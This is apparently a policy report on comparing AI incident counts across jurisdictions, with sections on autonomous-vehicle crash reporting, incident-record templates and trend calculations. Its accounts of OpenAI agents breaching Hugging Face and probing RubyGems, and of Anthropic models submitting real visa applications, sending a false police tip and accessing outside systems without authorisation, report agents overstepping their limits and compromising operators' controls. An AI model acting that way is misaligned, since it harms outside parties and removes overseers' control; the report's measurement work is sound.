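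New York copied California's definition, which will make the two states easier to compare. An earlier version of the RAISE Act applied to incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage. Under that threshold, New York might have recorded nothing for years while California received reports.

The OECD intends its framework as a benchmark for every jurisdiction. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the AI system and its economic setting. Adoption is voluntary, and the laws in the table already depart from the OECD's definition. For example, California's law has no trigger for human rights violations, which the OECD's definition includes.

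### One breach under several rules

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased.

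OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that officials in California, where the company is based, said the breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. A count of reportable incidents would therefore show one in the EU and none in California.

The wording of SB 53 helps explain the officials' answer. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was not catastrophic. The only other trigger is deception of the developer, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition includes serious harm to property, so a breach of a company's computers is more likely to qualify. Even so, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that similar future incidents may not be reportable there.

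The EU's count is probably too low as well. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described two other incidents that OpenAI had not formally reported. In one, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and it could not confirm the attempted exploit. In the other, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so a cautious company might have reported all three incidents and another company none.

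American federal guidance, published in October 2026 by three agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead defines a "control incident" by what the agent did. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agent must take significant actions nobody instructed, in a way that compromises its operator's controls. Harm to outsiders is not required, and the guidance has a separate category for near misses. The Hugging Face breach would very likely qualify. An Anthropic model's submission of 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website probably would too, although the department processed none of them. The guidance is voluntary, so the number of reports will depend on how willing each company is to make them.

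California's threshold may change. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would make the law more useful, but California's counts from before and after them would not be directly comparable.

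The breach also shows that an AI incident can belong to several countries. A road death occurs in one place, but in this case an American company's agents attacked a platform with users around the world, and the company reported the attack in Europe. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November. Anyone who adds up national registers could count such an event several times, or miss it if each authority expects another to record it.

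### The advantage of English

Where no law requires a report, comparisons depend on news-based databases, which probably record a larger share of incidents from countries whose news is in English. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 harmful AI incidents a year, and local journalists cover 100 in each. The first country's stories are all in English, while English-language outlets report only five of the second country's incidents. A database whose contributors read only English could include up to 100 incidents from the first country but at most five from the second, though the same number occurred in both.

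Those five incidents would also make the second country's incidents look unusually severe, because foreign editors are more likely to cover a death or a national scandal than a wrongly refused loan. If contributors who read the local language later joined the database, the country's count could rise twentyfold in a year.

Machine translation makes it easier to read more news, but harms that local journalists never covered would still be missing. A better check would be to search the database, separately for each country, for cases already known to a court or regulator, as suggested earlier for the AIID. If researchers found 20 out of 100 such cases from the first country and 2 out of 100 from the second, the reporting probabilities would be about 20% and 2%.

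Dividing by those percentages would give only a rough correction. With two matches in 100, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Ten recorded incidents might then represent 500 actual incidents, but the number could be anywhere from about 140 to more than 4,000. Until someone narrows that range, a ranking of countries by AIID or AIM entries would largely reflect differences in press coverage.

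### A common core and a conversion table

Countries don't need identical laws to produce comparable counts. They need a few facts recorded in the same way, and a public account of how their own categories relate to everyone else's. The problems above suggest a core of eight fields:

- an identifier for the event that every register uses
- the dates when it happened, when someone discovered it and when someone reported it
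- the country where the harm occurred and the country where the developer is based
- the outcome: harm, near harm, no harm or not stated
- the kind of harm, with the number of deaths
- the setting: public use, internal use or testing
- the source of the record and its language
- the local category and the version of the rule behind it

An incident's dates of occurrence, detection and report all matter because legal deadlines don't start when the incident happens. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A register organised by date of report would put the event in a different quarter from one organised by date of occurrence.

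Local categories can then stay as they are, as ETSC advises for national definitions of serious injury. Each register would publish a table that converts them into the common outcomes and harms, and say where the fit is poor. A few rows might look like this:

| Local category | Common category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Death, or serious injury | Someone must read each case to separate the two |
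| California: loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Death, or injury | Leaves out deaths and injuries without loss of control |
| AIID: near harm | Near harm | Good |
| OECD: hazard | Near harm, or no harm | Includes risks where nothing has happened yet |
| US federal guidance: control incident | None | Defined by the agent's actions, so the outcome needs separate coding |

The choice between possible matches can change the result, as it can when converting ICD-10-CM codes into ICD-9-CM. The published table should therefore have a version number and include the number of cases that had no clear match.

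Officials who run the registers could test the table by exchanging cases. Suppose EU and California officials each apply their own rules to the same 100 incidents. If the EU officials consider 60 reportable and the California officials 15, California's count would be a quarter of the EU's even if the same incidents happened in both places and every reportable one was reported. That ratio would hold only for a similar mix of incidents, and officials would have to measure it again whenever either law changed. Deaths are the best cases to start with because they need no severity scale, though officials would still have to agree on when an AI system helped cause one.

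## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Countries don't yet agree on what an AI incident is, but companies that put automated cars on American roads have had to report crashes under one national rule since 2021. One of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its driverless cars travel. Researchers can therefore compare the cars' rate of harm with that of human drivers, but they can't compare most other AI systems with people in this way.

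### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued the rule, Standing General Order 2021-01. It applies only to the companies that NHTSA names, currently 106 car makers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, treats two kinds of system differently. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. This second group includes robotaxis, as well as prototypes with a safety driver on board.

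Companies report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A driver may grab the wheel just before impact, so without the 30 seconds a company could leave out a crash that its system had caused.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
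| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Suppose a robotaxi and a privately owned car with Level 2 driver assistance engaged each run into a parked van, causing $3,000 of damage and no injuries. Only the robotaxi's crash produces a report. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for Level 2 systems, but these totals can't show which kind is safer because the reporting rules differ.

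NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, announced that the agency would keep the order in its current form. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency declined to collect mileage from every company. It regards the order as an early warning of defects rather than a means of ranking technologies, and it can still ask for a company's mileage during an investigation.

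### Why counts by maker mislead

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it from any source, such as the car's own data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. A maker whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of almost every airbag deployment, while one whose cars transmit nothing may have to wait for a complaint, which may not mention that the automated system was on.

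The next table compares two hypothetical makers of Level 2 systems.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting rule | 100 | 40 |
| Do the cars transmit crash data? | Yes | No |
| Crashes the maker learns of and reports | 90 | 8 |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 9 | 4 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

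Maker A files 11 times as many reports, although Maker B's system crashes twice as often per mile. Even after dividing by miles, A appears more than twice as dangerous as B. An analyst would also need the probability that each maker reports a crash, perhaps estimated from the overlap between its reports and police records.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes most Level 2 reports to Tesla and treats this as more a sign of fleet size than of higher risk per mile. That may be right, but nobody can test it without knowing how far people drive with each system on.

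The number of reports can also exceed the number of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 described 977 incidents. Companies had filed updates, and two companies often had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, duplicated every report from Cruise, the driverless-car business it owned. The current order requires a second company to report only if it has materially different information.

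Some records are in the wrong group. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies labelled some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and some automated driving systems as Level 2.

Other reports are incomplete because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the system version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and parts of the written account. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn from these redacted reports. If the version is missing, a reader may not know which of Tesla's two driver assistance products was in use.

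### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
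|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row, about 183, 80 and 3, and assume the human rates are exact. Chance adds little error to the human rates because they are based on billions of miles, but the ranges don't include any error in how Waymo constructed those rates.

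The injury result has been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

### Building the human rate

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, because the comparison covers only ordinary streets. They count the vehicles in those crashes and divide by the miles people drove.

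Counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes makes human crash rates comparable with those of robotaxis. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as bad if compared with their one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

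Abraham and colleagues ran into this problem when they divided vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles driven in California. They compared the result, 1.67 incidents per million miles, with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. A count of crashed vehicles would have been a better match. They caution that the database includes near misses and incidents from outside California, so the comparison would be weak even with matching units.

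Waymo next adjusts for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis go where customers want to travel. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 80% of their miles downtown, their crash rate should be compared with 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2.

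The crashes being compared also have to match in severity. For serious injuries, Waymo uses police reports for both its own vehicles and human drivers. For crashes with any injury, it compares injuries alleged in its own reports to NHTSA with those in police records of human-driven crashes, which leave out injuries the police never hear about.

### How much the correction matters

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, an estimate from Blincoe and colleagues. Police records would then contain the other 68%, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Reversing that step gives a recorded rate of about 2.57 per million miles. The next table shows the result for other assumptions.

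| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.21 | 79% |
| 32% (Waymo's assumption) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

The correction adds eight percentage points to the reduction, but Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes even without it.

For minor crashes, correcting for unreported crashes can reverse the comparison with human drivers. Suppose a fleet has two damage-only crashes per million miles and police record 1.5 for human drivers. The fleet's rate looks 33% higher. But if people fail to report 60% of such crashes, the true human rate is 3.75, and the fleet's rate is 47% lower. One answer on Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 69.7%, apparently a typing error for 59.7%. Using the wrong figure would raise the estimated human rate by a third.

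Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss only about 6% of serious injuries, so counts of serious crashes need much less correction. Correcting for that would leave Waymo's reduction at 95%. Waymo does not correct for underreporting of serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage slightly.

The figures for severe outcomes have a different weakness, which is that they are based on few cases. Waymo's total is three serious crashes, so three more would double it and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Some serious crashes could be missing from the total because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain a police report in time.

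A national correction may also be wrong for a particular city. Waymo acknowledges this and notes that there is no simple way to calculate a confidence interval for the 32%, because the estimate combines several sources.

### A check by outside researchers

Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting gap by removing minor crashes from the companies' reports, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read each account and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported the incident to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

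They first excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation disengaged, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. Of the 736 incidents left, they judged 22% definitely or possibly reportable. That 22% included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

That is 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of about 4.0. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is probably between 59% and 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

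The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged reportable. Driverless Waymo cars had roughly 350 incidents, or about seven per million miles, and the researchers considered fewer than one in five reportable. Comparing the rate for all incidents with the police records would have made Waymo's cars look much more dangerous than human drivers. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 incidents, nearly half of those they left out. Reasonable people could disagree about some of the exclusions, but probably not about that many.

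The reduction varied by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent standards for what people report to police. California's police records leave out many damage-only crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles has the same problem and a much larger reduction. Location may explain more, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, while Waymo's own method gives more weight to the districts where its cars operate. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco with that adjustment and counting only injury crashes.

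Neither method works for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, such as the share at intersections, for every company that files reports. The comparison can show which situations a system handles relatively badly, but not how often it crashes.

### When the reporting rule changed

Until June 2025, companies had to report any automated driving system crash that caused property damage, however minor. This brought in many trivial contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

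The new $1,000 threshold removed some of these reports, but not evenly. Suppose a fleet has 100 scrapes a year with other vehicles, each causing under $1,000 of damage. In 60 of them the other vehicle hits the robotaxi, and in 40 the robotaxi hits the other vehicle. Under the old rule the company reports all 100, and under the new one it reports only the 40. Reports fall by 60% although the number of scrapes is the same. The share of reported scrapes in which the robotaxi hits the other vehicle also rises from 40% to 100%.

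No set of human crash records uses such a lopsided rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its total with human records for crashes involving any damage or injury. It already considered that comparison the least trustworthy because people report so few minor crashes. It kept the comparisons for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies must report under both versions of the order. Teoh and colleagues avoided the change in the order by ending their study in December 2024 and applying their own threshold.

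The change also affected other fields. NHTSA removed the question about whether police were investigating, so Waymo now relies partly on internal records to identify crashes with a police report. NHTSA dropped the postcode from the form in June and restored it in September. It also began grouping crashes in its charts by the system that was engaged rather than the one fitted to the car.

*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an earlier amendment to the order that set a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged". In 2026, NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare.

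Researchers could still measure the 2025 break by bridge coding. Because the old rule was broader, they could apply the new thresholds to reports from 2024 and count how many would qualify. They would have to estimate the cost of damage from the written accounts, so some cases near $1,000 would be doubtful.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its employees wrote much of the research. The methods have passed peer review, and the company publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations. The IIHS study is a useful check on the analysis, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports.

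Insurance claims are a better check on the crash reports, because people outside Waymo file the claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo vehicles than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo, so it was not fully independent either.

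Critics also point to the choice of roads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Both comparisons leave freeways out of the human figures, so this doesn't bias the result for city streets. But the 82% reduction can't be assumed to hold on freeways, or in snow, which the five cities rarely get. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because it lacks hourly figures for human mileage. If its cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than humans do, the comparison understates their advantage, because crash rates are higher then.

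Robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo says that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

There is still little evidence on deaths. At the national average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than that would still have about a 4% chance of causing none over the same distance, so Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in which its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a company's simulation is weaker evidence than miles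 on the road.

Crash rates also leave out harms that involve no collision. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without contributing to a collision, the order requires no report, even if the patient dies because of the delay.

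### What chatbots and agents lack

The comparison was possible because several kinds of record already existed for cars. Few of them exist for other AI systems:

| What a comparison needs | Driverless cars | Chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to detect harm | Sensors record a collision | Logs show the reply, but seldom what the user did next | Logs show the action, but not always the damage |
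| A duty to report minor cases | Yes, in the United States | No | No |
| Regular figures for use | Waymo's mileage | Not for the relevant conversations | Not for the relevant tasks |
| Records of people doing the same job | Police crash records | Few records of how friends or counsellors reply | Companies' internal records of staff errors |
| An estimate of missing human cases | Driver surveys and insurance data | None in general use | None in general use |

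Chatbots are furthest from meeting these conditions. A crisis line might let researchers score its counsellors' replies, but many people who turn to a chatbot would otherwise have talked to a friend or to nobody. It isn't clear whether a fair comparison should use counsellors, friends or no conversation at all.

Agents that do office or software work look more promising. A company could count how often its agents and its staff delete data by mistake, per thousand tasks where deletion was possible. It would have to compare similar tasks, as Waymo compares similar streets, because managers may give agents the easier ones. It would also have to correct for underreporting by people, because an agent's log records every deletion, while an employee who deletes a file and restores it may never tell anyone.

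## A record format and a trend calculation, worked through

To compare AI agents with staff, or one year with the next, an analyst needs incident records they can correct. Several groups have published templates for incident records. Most of the fields describe the event, its cause and its harm, and few help an analyst calculate a trend.

### Four templates compared

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by CSET, lists what companies should have to report under a mandatory system, from the type of harm to the safeguards already in place. The list draws on AI databases and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields for incidents in networks such as telecoms and energy. When Agarwal and Nene compared these fields with the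 AIID and AIAAIC, six were missing from both, including severity, cause and software version.

Sidhu and colleagues offer a form that a reporter can submit early and update later. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry has no form for reporters, because its coders fill in each record from public sources.

| What an analyst needs | Dixon and Frase | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
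|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" kept apart from "none" | No | No | For dates, people affected and cost, but not for types of harm | Yes |
| A way to find duplicates | No | An incident ID only | An ID that links one reporter's updates | Permanent IDs, merging rules and a list of merged entries |
| Who or what chose the codes | No | No | No | For one set of labels |
| Version of the code list | No | No | No | For the same set of labels |
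| A figure for exposure | No | No | No | No |

Dixon and Frase's list is deliberately general, so an agency that adopted it could add an "unknown" box to every question. Agarwal and Nene's schema has eight harm fields but no rule for what a blank means.

Sidhu and colleagues' form is better at separating a known zero from a missing figure, because a reporter can mark the number of users affected as known, estimated or unknown. But the required question on types of harm has no box for "none" or "unknown", so an unticked box for psychological harm may mean only that nobody asked about it, as may a "Negligible" rating in the MIT tracker.

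Kumar and colleagues' coders enter "unknown" whenever the sources don't mention a fact. The sources didn't establish how safeguards had performed in 390 of the 487 records, and tool access was unknown in all of them. If the coders had entered "none" instead, the registry would have suggested that no safeguard operated in four fifths of the cases.

If a hospital and a software company separately report the same event on Sidhu and colleagues' form, each report gets its own ID, so the IDs alone don't reveal the duplicate. To find duplicates among 602 candidate entries, Kumar and colleagues compared the entries' identifiers, sources, quotations, companies, dates and titles. A curator checked every proposed match, and merging removed 115 entries, or 19%.

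The registry also records how some of its labels were assigned. For the OWASP risk categories, 271 records have at least one label that a curator chose, 175 have only labels from automatic rules, and five have labels that someone set by hand to override the rules. An analyst who distrusts the rules can leave out those 175 records. The registry has no figure for agreement between coders because its second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

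None of the templates has a field for exposure. Despite its name, Dixon and Frase's "exposed population size" is the number of people harmed, so if a chatbot distresses 50 of its 10,000 users, the entry is 50. A usage figure wouldn't fit well in an incident record, since the other 9,950 users had no incident. The database's keeper could store usage in a separate table, by product, version, country and month. Every incident record would then need those same four facts so that an analyst could match it to the usage figures.

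Some incident reports include a denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of its model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%. A database might list all nine runs as one incident, so its record should include both the nine and the 43. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards.

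A large number reported beside an incident count may measure the size of the search rather than exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of test sessions, which found three cases of a model gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed some sessions with internet access, and one of those contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access.

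### One record, filled in

Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer reports that when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the model submitted one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this group of incidents without naming the organisations.

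The record below uses the common core proposed for comparing countries and adds fields for the system, the coder and exposure. The identifier, the coder and the version of the code list are invented.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-2026-0001 | Assigned |
| Unit | One incident, 20 applications | Known |
| Dates of the event | May 2026 (1) and August 2026 (19) | Known to the month |
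| Date of discovery | Late September 2026 | Approximate |
| State Department told | 8 October 2026 | Known |
| Made public | 9 October 2026 | Known |
| Country of the event and of the developer | United States for both | Known |
| Setting | A test that reached a live website | Known |
| System | An Anthropic test model; the press reports give no version | Version unspecified |
| Outcome | Near harm or no harm | Unspecified |
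| Deaths | 0 | Inferred, since reporters would mention a death |
| Real people's details in the applications | – | Unspecified |
| Government staff time lost | – | Unspecified |
| Exposure: test runs that used this form | – | Unspecified; ask Anthropic |
| Local category | Probably a "control incident" under US federal guidance | Provisional |
| Sources | Curi and colleagues; Hoefer; Anthropic; all in English | Known |
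| Coder and code list | Coder A, no second coder; version 1.0 | Known |

The outcome is hard to code even though the department processed none of the applications. If an official spotted and rejected them, the AIID's rule for a near harm would fit, because someone outside the system prevented the damage. If incomplete applications never go any further, there may have been nothing to prevent. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases in its report as minimal, but that is the company's own assessment, and it still allows for some impact.

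An editor also has to choose what counts as one incident. The editor could open one record for the whole episode, one for each month or one for each application, so the same fault could add one, two or 20 incidents to a yearly total. A campaign with many parts gets a single record under Kumar and colleagues' rules. A single record should still give the number of applications, so that someone using a different rule can recount.

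Even the end date depends on the template. Dixon and Frase ask for the dates of the first and last known events, which were in May and August. Sidhu and colleagues ask when the system returned to normal functioning. The end date on their form would be unknown, because the government said only that the activity had stopped.

The most important missing figure is exposure, meaning how many times the model encountered the broken practice page. If it encountered the page 20 times and used the real form every time, the failure rate was 100%. If it used the real form 20 times in 20,000 encounters, the rate was 0.1%. Anthropic may be able to count the encounters from its logs. It gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and because they asked not to be named, but a count of test runs would be unlikely to reveal those weaknesses or the organisations'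 names.

### From 100 and 180 cases to a rate

An invented category, harmful medical advice from chatbots, illustrates how such records become a trend. A database has 100 cases coded to this category in one year and 180 in the next. Over the same period, the number of cases whose sources were too vague to code falls from 60 to 20 as news reports become more detailed. Each year, the database's keeper follows up a sample of the vague cases and finds that half of the sample belongs to the category.

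| Step | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases coded to the category | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Unspecified pool | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Half of the pool | 30 | 10 | −67% |
| Recorded cases in the category | 130 | 190 | +46% |
| Reporting probability | 0.20 | 0.25 | +25% |
| Estimated harms | 650 | 760 | +17% |
| Users | 10 million | 20 million | +100% |
| Harms per million users | 65 | 38 | −42% |

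The counts need no correction for coding errors. The keeper's audits found a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 90% in both years, so as many cases were wrongly put into the category as wrongly left out. The corrected count is the coded count multiplied by the positive predictive value and divided by the sensitivity (× 0.90 ÷ 0.90), which leaves it unchanged.

The reporting probabilities come from searching the database for cases already known to a regulator. In the first year it contained 20% of them, so 130 recorded cases represent 130 ÷ 0.20, or 650 harms. In the second year it contained 25%, so 190 recorded cases represent 760 harms.

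An analyst can easily correct for the same problem twice at this step. To avoid this, the analyst must count a known case as found if the database has any record of it, even under "unspecified". Counting only cases under the right heading would put the share of known cases found in the first year at about 15% rather than 20%. That lower figure already allows for the vague cases, so the analyst would need to divide the raw count of 100 by it. Dividing 130 by it would give about 850 harms instead of 650.

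The whole calculation can be written as a chain of ratios between the two years:

1.80 × 0.81 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.58

The raw count of harmful advice rose by a factor of 1.80. We multiply this by 0.81 to adjust for the smaller unspecified pool, by 0.80 for better reporting and by 0.50 for the doubling of users. The product is 0.58, so harm per user in the second year was 58% of its earlier level. Someone who published only the raw count would report an 80% rise in harmful advice.

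### How wrong would the inputs have to be?

The rate falls by 42% only if the inputs are right. The next table changes one or two of them at a time.

| Assumption | Change in harms | Change in harms per user |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +17% | −42% |
| Reporting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.125 | +17% | −42% |
| Reporting stayed at 0.20 | +46% | −27% |
| Reporting fell to 0.146 | +100% | None |
| None of the pool belonged in year 1, all of it in year 2 | +60% | −20% |
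| All of the pool belonged in year 1, none of it in year 2 | −10% | −55% |

Halving both reporting probabilities doubles the estimated harms in each year but does not change the trend. Calculating the trend therefore requires only the ratio of the two probabilities. If the regulator's cases are easier to find than most, the estimate of 760 harms would be wrong, but the 42% fall could still be right.

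The fall in the rate disappears if the second year's reporting probability was 190 ÷ (65 × 20), or about 0.146. If the probability was lower, the rate rose. The fall also disappears if the database's 20 million users were really 11.7 million, for example because many accounts were inactive.

Two moderate errors can distort the trend as much as one large error. If none of the first year's vague cases belonged to the category but all of the second year's did, the totals are 100 and 200. With twice as many users and a reporting probability that stayed at 0.20, the rate is unchanged.

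The size of the search matters as well. Suppose the keeper looked for 200 known cases each year and found 40 and then 50. Allowing for chance in those searches, the fall in harm per user is between about 16% and 59%. With 40 known cases a year, of which the keeper found eight and then ten, the range runs from a 74% fall to a 33% rise. Both searches give the same reporting probabilities, but only the larger one is evidence that the rate fell. (Chance variation in the recorded cases would widen both ranges a little.)

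The number of harms is less certain than the rate. Even with the larger search, the number could have fallen by 19% or risen by 69%. In this category, harm per user probably fell, but nobody can tell whether more or fewer people received harmful advice.

### What to publish beside a trend

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and change any input. Anyone who publishes a trend should therefore give, for each year:

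- the raw count and the size of each residual category
- the share of unspecified cases assigned to the category, how the keeper chose it, and the result if none or all of them belonged there
- the coding audit as a table of counts, with the version of the code list and of any model that did the coding
- how many known cases the keeper searched for and how many the database contained
- the exposure figure, its unit and its source
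- the case definition in force and the date of the data

The last thing to publish is the break-even point, the change in the share of harms reported that would by itself explain the trend. It is useful even when the keeper has no estimate of that share. In the example, recorded cases per million users fell by 27%, from 13 to 9.5. The keeper could publish that figure and add that harm per user also fell unless the share of harms reported dropped by 27% or more. Readers could then judge whether such a drop was likely.

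### The cost of a long form

Better records require more information, which someone has to supply. Sidhu and colleagues' form has 17 required fields, although the system fills in the date and several others need only a tick. Dixon and Frase argue that simple, practical categories encourage more reports than sophisticated ones. That is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. The closest evidence in injury coding is the drop in external cause coding when American hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM's longer list.

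In the worked example, a long form could hide a rise in harm. Suppose the keeper introduces one in the second year and the reporting probability falls to 0.15 instead of rising to 0.25. The database would then record 114 of the 760 harms, down from 130 recorded cases the year before. Recorded cases would fall 12% while actual harms rose 17%.

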